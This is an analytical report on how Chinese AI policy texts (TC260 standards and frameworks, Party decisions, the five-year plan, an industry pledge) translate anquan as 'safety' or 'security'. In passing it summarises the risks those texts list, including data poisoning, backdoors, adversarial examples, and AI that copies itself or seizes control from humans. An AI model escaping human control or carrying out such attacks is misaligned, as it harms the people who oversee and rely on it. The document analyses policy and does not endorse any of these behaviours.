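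The examples in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) concern the content of a model's answers, not break-ins. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software, and the annotator writes a reply that refuses and recommends legal copies. In another, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine. The good reply explains that the laws of physics rule it out, while the bad one gives design steps, including a reminder to fit safety valves. The standard classifies the risk in the first example as a commercial violation and in the second as an inaccurate answer. At least 3 percent of a company's annotations should be of this kind, with at least 200 for each risk.

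The same standard requires organisers of annotation work to take ordinary security measures: checking their platforms for vulnerabilities, keeping logs, keeping unauthorised people out of the workplace, and cancelling the access of anyone who leaves. CSET's summaries of both drafts describe "safety and security" as covering people's physical safety and the prevention of disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticises Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly.

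### What a "security assessment" assesses

Companies apply these requirements in an anquan assessment (安全评估), which English-language writers often call a "security assessment" and CSET calls a "safety assessment". The 2025 standard is mainly for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning services, such as popular chatbots, through which people might influence public opinion or get others to act together. The criterion is a service's possible effect on society. A bank's internal fraud-detection system may need far better protection from hackers, but the standard does not cover it because it does not offer content to the public.

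Under TC260-003, a company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The assessor goes through the requirements clause by clause and records each as conforming, not conforming or not applicable. If the company has used a different measure that works equally well, it can explain this and provide evidence. It submits the report when it registers the service. For an assessment done in-house, at least three responsible people sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment, and the person in charge of the part on legality. The company's head of cybersecurity may sign for the whole assessment, which makes the word "security" in the English name seem more accurate than it is.

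Assessors under the standard spend most of their effort sampling training data for banned content, putting questions to the model, and checking what the service offers its users. They read the user agreement, try the complaint channels, and check that users need no more than four clicks to reach the setting that keeps their conversations out of training. In a typical cybersecurity test, by contrast, specialists try to break into a system and report how far they got.

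The assessment also covers attacks, but assessors check the defences against backdoors and malicious inputs by reading the company's technical plans, audit reports and logs. The standard does not require them to attack the model, and although it sets a 90 percent pass rate for content, it sets none for resisting attacks. A model could withstand every known attack and still fail because too many of its answers contained one of the 31 risks.

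"Safety assessment" is the better translation, but English-speaking AI researchers might wrongly take it to mean tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. The 2025 standard contains no such tests, so a Chinese company's report that its model meets every requirement provides very little information about those dangers.

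## The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 covers loss of human control and help with making weapons in a separate document, 人工智能安全治理框架, whose official English title is "AI Safety Governance Framework". The committee issued version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It released each version during China's annual cybersecurity week, with its own English text. Six months before version 1.0, the committee had used "security" in the English title of its document on generative AI.

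The framework is voluntary guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) nevertheless treats it as a good guide to official thinking. The CAC oversaw the project, and the contributors to version 2.0 include Alibaba, Huawei, and leading laboratories and universities. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect Chinese officials to turn their framework into binding standards much faster.

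### The classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, 13 "inherent" and 13 "application". Inherent risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its data, and the systems it runs on. Application risks come from its use, and the framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The 26 risks include all four concerns that *anquan* can refer to.

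| Concern | Example from version 1.0 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | An attacker poisons the training data, which makes the model less accurate | Inherent |
| Accidents | A hallucination or wrong decision in self-driving or medical diagnosis puts people in danger | Application |
| Misuse | Someone without expertise uses AI to design a biological weapon | Application |
| Political control | AI-generated content threatens "ideological security" | Application |

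Like CAICT's division into endogenous and derivative anquan, these classes do not separate safety from security. The inherent class includes both hallucinations and adversarial examples, which are inputs that attackers design to fool a model. It also includes the risk, which fits none of the four concerns, that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off China's supply of chips, software and tools.

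Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks. The framework classifies it as an ethical risk and describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The only technical countermeasure, covered in one sentence, is emergency controls on AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure.

Version 2.0 adds a third class, "derivative" risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes these as the wider effects of large-scale AI use on society and the environment. (SESEC is a project, co-financed by the European Commission, that follows Chinese standards for European organisations.) *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gives examples such as falling demand for labour, data centres that use too much electricity, land and water, and users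 who become emotionally dependent on humanlike AI. Jiang also lists loss of control as a derivative risk, so the drafters appear to have moved it out of the application class.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also had a derivative class of risks, but that version's official text has only the other two classes. CAICT uses "derivative" more broadly than TC260 does, to include hijacked software agents.

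The other main addition is a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. Officials are to grade a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. The law firm DLA Piper had pointed out in *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) that version 1.0, unlike the European Union's AI Act, sorted risks by kind rather than by level. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

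### Loss of control and open-source models in version 2.0

Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 goes deeper into catastrophic risks than version 1.0. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep control of the final decision at critical stages of an AI system. The drafters also suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. This is much more specific than the one sentence on this in version 1.0.

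Two Chinese experts also saw this as a major change. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, listed the attention to extreme risks among the most important updates. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". Both were writing commentaries to explain the framework, and Wang's appeared on the website of the regulator, the CAC, so they had little reason to play down the changes.

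Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The drafters describe two main dangers. Flaws in a base model can spread to every system built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models." Version 1.0 had already described how flaws spread, but it mentioned open source only as something to encourage. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only asks for better assessment of how flaws spread. They still consider it significant that the drafters acknowledged the misuse of open models at all, since Chinese developers release so many of them.

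The framework uses "loss of control" in two ways. In one, AI escapes human control. In the other, knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons gets out of control, because models learn it from their training data and terrorists could then obtain it. This second use is about misuse and does not require the AI to do anything its developers didn't intend, so someone counting mentions of "loss of control" to measure China's concern about runaway AI would have to leave it out. Version 1.0 already proposed one of the remedies, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, in almost the same sentence.

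Sheehan and Singer do not conclude that these dangers have become the government's priority. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks without, in their view, clearly ranking them. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer expect that to continue. They also interpret the fear of runaway AI as partly political, because the Party would lose control of it too.

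### How anquan becomes "safety" and "security" in the official English

The title uses "safety", but the first principle in version 1.0 is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", with equal emphasis on development and security. TC260 took this wording from the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, the October 2023 statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the framework is meant to implement. The ministry's Chinese text has 安全观 ("anquan outlook") for the first phrase and 发展和安全并重 ("development and anquan equally weighted") for the second. Diplomats had already settled on "security" in both, and TC260's translators kept it. Two items later in the list, the translators wrote "AI safety risks".

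The passage on AI-generated content, headed "Risks of information and content safety", shows the same variation within a few lines. It warns of threats to "the safety of citizens' lives and property", to national security and to "ideological security". The Chinese text uses anquan in all four phrases. An English reader would probably understand "content safety" as protecting users from upsetting or harmful material, and might not expect it to cover ideology.

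Section 5 of version 1.0, on governance measures, is long enough for a count. It gives the following figures, with the headings included.

| English wording in section 5 | Times | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| "safety" alone | 16 | Risks, incidents, hazards, protection, education, talent, governance, standards |
| "security" alone | 6 | Data (2), the supply chain (2), vulnerabilities (1), threats (1) |
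| Both words together | 3 | Risk governance, incidents, issues for a United Nations body to coordinate |

The count leaves out two uses of "safe" and one of "cybersecurity". The translators used "security" six times, for data and supply chains, where it is the usual English term, and for weaknesses and threats that suggest an attacker. They wrote "AI safety hazards, AI security threats" in a single sentence, so they evidently knew the distinction English-speaking engineers make between the two words.

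The three uses of both words are harder to explain. In the passage on emergency response, the translators wrote "safety incidents" and then, two sentences later, "AI safety and security incidents". The body of the document has a heading on "AI safety talents", but the table at the end, which matches risks to remedies, lists the same measure as training talent in "AI safety and security". The measure on public education changes in the same way between the heading and the table. Nothing in the context suggests that the drafters meant the table to cover more than the headings, so a lawyer or analyst should not treat the added "security" as a difference in meaning.

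China Daily's bilingual word-of-the-day column (2025) translates anquan as both "safety" and "security" in a single sentence, which reports that China released version 2.0 of the framework during cybersecurity week. The Chinese sentence uses anquan in the names of both the framework and the week. The English version calls the framework a "safety governance framework" and the week a "cyberspace security promotion campaign".

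### Possible reasons for "safety"

TC260 gives no reason for the word in version 1.0, and the CAC's announcement of version 2.0 does not mention the choice either, so any explanation is conjecture.

The most obvious explanation is that TC260 had foreign readers in mind. Calling a Chinese document "AI Safety" would make it part of the discussion that other governments had begun with their AI safety summits and institutes. The drafters present version 1.0 as a way to build consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. They also propose a United Nations institution for AI governance and study of an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries a stronger voice. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published on the English pages of the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presented version 2.0 in a similar way.

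Sheehan and Singer consider the foreign audience secondary. They point out that version 1.0 led to domestic standards within months, and that officials released version 2.0 at a domestic event when they could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. This is a good argument about the framework as a whole but a weaker one about its English title, because the officials and companies that will use the framework in China read it in Chinese. The English version is for foreigners, whatever the document's main purpose.

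A better objection is that the Chinese government's own English website used the word "security". The day after the release of version 1.0, it carried *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. If officials planned to present the framework abroad as being about "safety", they apparently hadn't told the state's English-language writers to use that word.

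The reason may also be more bureaucratic. TC260 used "security" for its generative AI document in February 2024, "safety" for the framework that September, "security" again for the national standards of April 2025, and "safety" for version 2.0. This rules out a lasting change of mind about how to translate anquan. Each family of documents seems to have kept its own English term. The national standards belong to a series whose titles begin with "Cybersecurity technology", where "security" is the natural word, while the framework had no such series to match. The framework's coverage of accidents and loss of control may also have favored "safety", although subject matter clearly did not decide the title of the generative AI standard.

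### The rival titles

Liza Mark of the law firm Haynes Boone used "Security" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), although the official English title, which has "Safety", was available. The article prints the Chinese title beside the English one and quotes the opening of TC260's English text, so Mark had almost certainly seen "Safety" and either preferred "Security" or took the title from another source. DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a notice for compliance staff, uses "safety" in its headline and "Security" in the framework's name just below.

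DLA Piper's lawyers kept the word "Safety" but still warned clients about political control. In their summary, they advise AI companies to screen training data and outputs for anything inconsistent with "China's core ideology of socialism". The official English text of version 1.0 contains no reference to socialism. The lawyers present this ideology as a consideration reflected in many of the framework's measures, evidently drawing on their knowledge of China's other content rules. A client who read only their summary would learn more about censorship than one who read only the official text, but might wrongly think that TC260 had spelled out the ideological requirement in the framework.

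SESEC has used both "Safety" and "Security" in the framework's English title. *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework*, its web page on version 1.0, uses "Safety" and links to the official English text. *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China*, its December 2024 report, calls the same document the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework". SESEC returned to "Safety" for version 2.0. European companies that follow SESEC's work could easily conclude that TC260 had issued two frameworks, one on safety and one on security.

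A similar split followed in January 2025, when TC260 asked for comments on a draft plan for the standards that would put version 1.0 into practice. SESEC linked only to a Chinese original, and English-language writers did not agree on a title:

- SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* uses "Security" for both the plan and the framework behind it.
- MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025), from a regulatory news service, also uses "security".
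- Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* has "Safety" in the title of the entry and "Security" in its description.
- Sheehan and Singer call it the "AI Safety Standards System".

An earlier version of the plan, which SESEC described in December 2024, contained 43 current and planned projects on subjects from terminology and risk grading to data, supply chains and AI agents. SESEC's consistent use of "security" leads to some strange English. Where the official text of the framework has "ethical risks", SESEC's notice on the plan lists "ethical security" among the types of application risk. The term covers discrimination and AI that seizes control from humans, though few English speakers could guess this.

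Writers agreed more on which word to use for version 2.0. China Daily's *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024) had called version 1.0 a framework on "artificial intelligence security", but a year later the newspaper's articles used "safety". MLex had used "security" for the draft plan, but its *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls, align with global trends* used "safety". Writers seem to have adopted the official title gradually.

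One exception is CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, where the words "ChatGPT said:" still appear above the opening paragraph. Someone evidently pasted in the chatbot's text, so the word "security" may have come from ChatGPT. According to the page, the framework should make AI development "secure, trustworthy, and controllable", while Geopolitechs' translation of the CAC's announcement has "safe, trustworthy, and controllable".

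Chinese researchers who write about the same risks also have no fixed English translation for anquan. Two papers in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering translate it differently in their titles, though they share two authors, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "security" in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, which divides risks into inherent and application risks, as TC260 does. Li, Qi and Fang use "safety" in *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*. There may be a reason for the difference, since the first team scores risks with a version of DREAD, a cybersecurity method, and the second tests its framework on an AI assistant for doctors.

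### Which title fits better

"Safety" fits the framework better than "security". By a rough count, only four of the 26 risks in version 1.0 are purely about attacks on AI systems: theft and tampering, adversarial examples, backdoors, and threats to computing infrastructure. Attackers are one of several causes of another four. The others range from hallucinations and bias to criminal uses of AI and changes in employment. English speakers would discuss many of these under AI safety, and some under neither safety nor security. Version 2.0 moves further from "security", with a new class of social risks and an appendix on human control.

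The framework covers more than the word "safety" suggests. Under "Safety guidelines", for example, TC260 advises government departments and operators of critical infrastructure to use strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, which English-speaking engineers would call security. Readers expecting a document about AI accidents would also be surprised by the complaint about export restrictions and the warning that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare" and to interfere in other countries' social systems.

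"Security" in the title would better prepare readers for those passages. But people who study loss of control might then skip the framework, even though it is one of the more detailed official Chinese texts on their subject. Nobody seems to have documented either title misleading a reader in this way.

"Safety and security" would have been a more accurate translation than either word alone, although it still does not convey any ideological meaning. TC260's own translators used the phrase for the table at the end of version 1.0.

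## The Third Plenum decision and the plans and laws that followed

Party leaders have also written about AI anquan, far more briefly than TC260 but with far more authority. The Party's Central Committee holds a Third Plenum about once every five years to set economic and social policy. At its 2024 Third Plenum, the committee adopted a long reform plan on 18 July and published the Chinese text three days later. The plan has sixty items, on subjects from pensions to the army. Item 51 contains a clause that drew foreign analysts' attention, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or "establish an AI anquan supervision system".

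The Party's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official English version, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), in which the committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan offers a more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." On the day the Chinese text came out, Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) had already called it an "AI security supervision system". Another version appears in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a partial translation of a Party study guide by Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

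| Translator | 安全 (anquan) | 监管 (jianguan) |
|---|---|---|
| Official English | safety | oversight |
| Sheehan | safety | supervision and regulation |
| Bloomberg | security | supervision |
| Interpret: China | "safety" in a heading, "security" in the text below it | regulatory |

A company might care more about the last column than about anquan, because "regulatory" suggests binding rules, while "oversight" could mean little more than an office that watches for problems. The official translators also presented making AI safe as the system's purpose, whereas the Chinese noun phrase only gives AI anquan as the system's subject.

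### Sheehan's argument from position

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), an interview for the China Media Project, Sheehan said that when Party leaders had earlier used anquan about AI, they had mostly meant ideology, political stability and control of content. He thought this had begun to change over the previous year, and that the plenum clause was some of the best evidence.

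Sheehan's argument begins with the clause's position in the national security part of the document, under an item on "public security governance". In the official English text, this item (51) starts with emergency command and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological risks. Cybersecurity and AI share the last sentence. Sheehan infers that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, similar to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. The English heading may make readers think of the police instead, because the translators call them "public security organs" elsewhere in the document.

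Sheehan then turns to item 40, in the part on culture, where the committee promises to improve the mechanisms for "developing and managing" generative AI. The neighbouring sentences are about online content, public opinion and the protection of minors. Since the document covers AI-generated content there, he is confident that the leaders meant something else by AI anquan in item 51.

The inference about scale is convincing, but it doesn't show that "safety" is a better translation than "security". The other subjects in item 51 include deliberate harm as well as accidents. A laboratory can leak a pathogen by mistake or a terrorist can release one, and cybersecurity is largely about attackers. The official translation uses "biosafety and biosecurity" for the single Chinese term 生物安全, but only "safety" for AI in the next sentence. "AI safety and security", as in the 2025 white paper, would have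 been just as accurate. The position of the clause is therefore good evidence that political control was not its main subject, but weak evidence that the leaders were thinking of accidents more than attacks or misuse.

Unlike Sheehan, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, presents the AI anquan system as part of the plan to manage generative AI, although the two clauses are eleven items apart. Its article treats TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released seven weeks after the plenum document, as a first indication of what the system would look like. If that is right, the system covers content after all, since the framework does. But the connection is the China Media Project's inference, and TC260 tied the framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative, not to the plenum's decision.

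### What the Party's own commentaries add

Sheehan tested his interpretation against material the Party published over the following weeks and found "mixed signals". An official explainer listed risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the catastrophic risks that Western writers discuss under the term "AI safety".

A commentary in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee, fits his argument much better. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Sheehan translated both phrases, and another translator might have written "frontier security technology", so the word "safety" isn't evidence for his reading. The rest of the wording does support him with either word, because the controllability of large general-purpose models is a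 central subject of AI safety research.

The study guide that Interpret: China translated was compiled by two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department. Question 97 is why China needs the AI anquan system, and the answer mentions changes in employment, effects on law and social ethics, violations of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. Sheehan's description of the official explainer is so similar that the two are probably the same text, in which case the guide is not independent evidence and can't count as a third test.

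The guide gives more detail than his summary. It places AI anquan within Xi's national security doctrine and predicts that AI will affect government management, economic security and social stability, a scope broad enough to include political concerns. It also warns against "development first, governance later" and against growth that sacrifices anquan. But it mentions neither AI that escapes human control nor banned content.

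The guide's best support for Sheehan is a comparison with other countries. It cites American standards, European rules and the summit Britain held in 2023 to show that governments everywhere take AI anquan seriously. The guide evidently uses "anquan" to include whatever the British meant by "AI safety".

English readers could easily miss this, because Interpret: China calls the AI Safety Summit the "AI Security Summit". Translating anquan as "security" is defensible in the rest of the passage, but renaming a well-known event is a mistake. The translation also uses "AI safety" in the heading of Question 97 and "AI security" in the first line of the answer, although the Chinese term is the same in both. Nobody seems to have documented a reader being misled by either.

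Sheehan's case also rests on who was advising the leadership. In 2021 the computer scientist Wen Gao coauthored a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans. He and his coauthors argued that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Gao had also taught the Politburo's only study session on AI up to that point, in 2018. In 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control. The leaders had therefore almost certainly heard of the problem by July 2024, but this doesn't establish that they were referring to it when they used the term AI anquan in item 51.

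Official study materials on the decision carry some weight because Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited them, according to Kwan Yee Ng's talk *AI Policy in China*. Even so, the texts that Sheehan examined do not make clear which dangers the clause covers, or whether 监管 would mean new laws, tests that companies must pass, or a new institution. Sheehan concluded only that the Party saw AI anquan in the context of large-scale threats to the public and planned to do something about them.

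### The April 2025 study session

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since Gao's. Two American think tanks, CSIS and CSET, translated the summary published by state media, CSIS in Interpret: China's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) and CSET in its version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Both translate anquan as "safe" in the opening paragraph, where Xi asks for AI to develop in a direction that is 有益、安全、公平. Interpret: China has "beneficial, safe, and equitable" and CSET has "beneficial, safe, and fair".

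The two translations again agreed on the main passage about risk. Xi called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI. Neither translation uses a slash to give both meanings of *anquan* here or notes the ambiguity, although Sheehan believes leaders had long used almost the same formula to mean national security and sovereign control over the technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* also uses "safe" for Xi's words.

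Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" but named no specific danger. Concordia AI reported that the Chinese government had never used this phrase about AI before, and that the three systems were among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also found the language much more specific than the plenum's call for a supervision system.

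However, only one of the eight paragraphs in the summary is mainly about risk, and most of the others are about chips, data, research and industry. One contribution to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session concentrated on Xi's interest in getting AI into use across the economy, which the summary's title also emphasises. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision and has rarely spoken in public about large models. The leaders apparently wanted a lesson on AI in general more than one on the dangers of the most advanced systems.

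On 22 September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that were the first detailed rules on emergency response and show how officials interpreted Xi's request. They cover three types of incident, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* calls content security, data security and cyberattacks. Content incidents involve information that the national standards define as harmful or illegal, but also AI that shares hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops working.

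TC260's guidelines grade incidents on four levels. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Companies must prepare response teams, run drills, and report significant incidents to regulators. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines don't mention loss of control, and the only dangerous misuse they mention, briefly, is AI-driven cyberattacks. Concordia AI hopes companies could later use the same procedures for more extreme risks. So far, officials have turned a speech that English readers know as a call for "safety" into procedures for attacks and banned content.

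### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

China revised its 2017 Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It also commits the state to better ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and evaluation, and what Concordia AI translates as "safety/security oversight". Finally, it supports using technologies such as AI to manage cybersecurity.

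The slash is appropriate here. The article covers evaluating the risks of AI and writing ethical guidelines for it, which go well beyond protection from hackers, even though a reader would expect "security" in a law on cybersecurity. The last provision is about AI as a means of defence, which CAICT had also included in its 2018 definition of AI anquan.

In a March 2026 newsletter looking back at the change, Concordia AI wrote that "AI safety language" had entered the law. That is reasonable shorthand for readers who already follow Chinese AI policy. The legal article contains no rules on the safety of advanced models, though someone who saw only that phrase might expect them. It is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, and by Concordia AI's account it creates no new obligations for developers. It also doesn't address any specific risk, not even the use of AI in cyberattacks,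 which would have been the obvious one to include in this law.

### "AI safety" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's five-year plans set priorities for the whole government and influence what officials spend money on. The fifteenth, for 2026 to 2030, was published in March 2026 during the annual meetings of the national legislature and its advisory body. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all thirty mentions of AI in the plan and presents its findings under the heading "AI safety enters China's Five-Year Plan for the first time".

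Taken literally, the heading is wrong, as the article makes clear a few paragraphs later. The previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, already contained a short reference to "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". That earlier reference also affects Sheehan's comment to Colville that the plenum decision was the first document at such a high level to refer directly to AI safety. His claim depends on his qualification that he meant public safety rather than content safety.

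The new plan says much more about this than the old one. It covers risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in wording very close to Xi's in April 2025. Xi's translators wrote "technology monitoring", where Concordia AI has "safety monitoring". The plan also provides for stronger algorithm registration, better laws and ethical guidelines, and what Concordia AI calls "security assessments". These are presumably the existing anquan assessments for chatbots, which mostly test for banned content. So an article about "AI safety" in the plan uses "security" for the measure that does most to enforce political control.

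Concordia AI's coverage of other documents from the meetings also mixes "safety" and "security". It writes that the state planning agency wants an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework", while Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wants an "AI security emergency management mechanism". Both proposals are about preparing for things that go wrong with AI, and a reader cannot tell from the English whether the difference in wording means anything.

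Concordia AI found only three concrete examples of risk in the plan: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. It called them "a narrow slice" of the possible dangers. All three mainly involve people misusing AI or data, though a privacy breach can also be accidental. None involves a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. The plan focuses much more on jobs, with repeated commitments to monitor AI's effect on employment and to retrain workers.

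The deepfake example makes it harder to equate AI anquan with AI safety in the Western sense. In September 2024 Sheehan had told Colville that deepfakes would not fall under the concept of 人工智能安全 then appearing in policy documents, because the term referred to loss of control and very large catastrophes. He regarded deepfakes as a matter of compliance with the CAC's content rules. By that definition, the plan's only examples of AI risk are not about AI safety. The drafters may not have thought of the three examples as anquan problems, but in that case the plan gives no examples of anquan problems.

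The headline is accurate if "AI safety" simply translates AI anquan and "enters" means that the subject now gets substantial space, but not if it is taken to mean that China's five-year plan addresses catastrophic risk. Concordia AI doesn't claim this in the article, and considers it sensible to avoid naming specific risks in a document meant to last five years. The omission is also only weak evidence that officials are unconcerned. At a press conference during the same meetings, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, emphasised anquan and added that AI must "remain under the control of people".

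Another translation could make the plan seem more focused on advanced AI than it is. The plan calls for "exploring pathways" to 通用人工智能, which Concordia AI translates as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In English, AGI usually means a future system that can match humans at most intellectual work. Concordia AI cautions that the Chinese term can also mean just "general artificial intelligence". The Party's study guide, for example, used the term in 2024 for the large models that already existed.

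Xi was more explicit a few months after the plan, when he used the words "loss of control" (失控) in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. A contributor to the *Forum* on the speech from DigiChina, by then a Stanford University project, believes this was his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, but doubts that he meant what AI safety researchers mean, which is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. His distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) is a possible sign that he did, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But CAICT and TC260 also use 内生 for jailbreaks and poisoned data, so it is unclear from the word which flaws he had in mind.

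In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Later that month the newsletter covered version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

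## The companies' safety pledge and China's AI safety institute

On 24 December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, endorsed a pledge on AI anquan, the 人工智能安全承诺, or "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, organised it. The pledge is voluntary, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* calls it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. Seven weeks later in Paris, eight Chinese research institutions launched a joint body as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

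### The six commitments

The alliance released the pledge in Chinese and English. In the English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), each company first promises to appoint someone responsible for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team and manage risks throughout a system's life. It also promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions when it releases a model as open source. The second commitment is to test models before each release or update, partly by red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous or faulty behaviour. For large models, the testing priorities are reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as industry, healthcare, finance and law.

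The third and fourth commitments cover security in the engineers' sense. Companies promise to look for poisoned training data, encrypt the data they hold, and run penetration tests (simulated break-ins) on their hardware and software. The fifth commitment is to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries. The sixth is to study new risks, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

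The pledge therefore covers attacks and accidents. It does not mention the Party, ideology or banned content, but it also does not mention any catastrophe. Its closest reference to loss of human control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements."

In July 2025 CnAISDA, the body that the research institutions had launched in Paris, published a slightly longer version with Chinese and English side by side, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The Chinese in this table comes from that version.

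| Chinese | English, December 2024 | English, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 安全承诺 (title) | Safety Commitments | Security and Safety Commitments |
| 安全团队 (teams) | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| 模型安全测试 (model testing) | safety and security testing | security and safety testing |
| 数据安全 (data) | security | security |
| 基础设施安全 (infrastructure) | infrastructure security | infrastructure security |
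| 前沿安全研究 (frontier research) | frontier safety and security research | frontier safety and security research |
| 安全治理 (governance) | safety governance | safety, security and governance |

The translators used "security" alone for data and infrastructure, as English-speaking engineers would, and mostly used both "safety" and "security" elsewhere. In 2025 they added "security" to the title and put it first in some phrases but not in others. They also translated "anquan governance" as "safety, security and governance", as if governance were a separate subject.

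In the English version of the pledge, companies promise to "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models". The Chinese version makes clear that this means preventing leaks, because the phrase comes at the end of a longer sentence about trade secrets, users' private information and the material users upload, which models must not illegally output. Readers of the English who know about Chinese censorship might mistake it for a promise to block forbidden answers.

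The sixth commitment changed most in 2025. CAICT presented the new text as adding the prevention of frontier risks, and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) also finds marginally more emphasis on those risks. But the risk added to the commitment is misuse (滥用) in high-risk settings, and the new text drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements. The older version therefore contains slightly more about the Chinese companies' views on loss of control.

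### Singer's comparison with Seoul

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) found a "strong similarity" between the pledge and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets of companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can and can't do, and internal structures to manage risk. Some of the wording is identical, so Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He sees a habit in China of launching a domestic version of an international idea, in "Party-speak", before joining the international effort. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit.

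Singer also lists differences. The Chinese companies promise more on data and infrastructure, and they specifically address open-source releases. The Seoul commitments focus on red lines, meaning that a company decides in advance which risks would be unacceptable and what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese text has only the "baselines", with no consequence for a model that fails to meet them, so it lacks the part of the Seoul commitments that deals most directly with catastrophic risk. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy.

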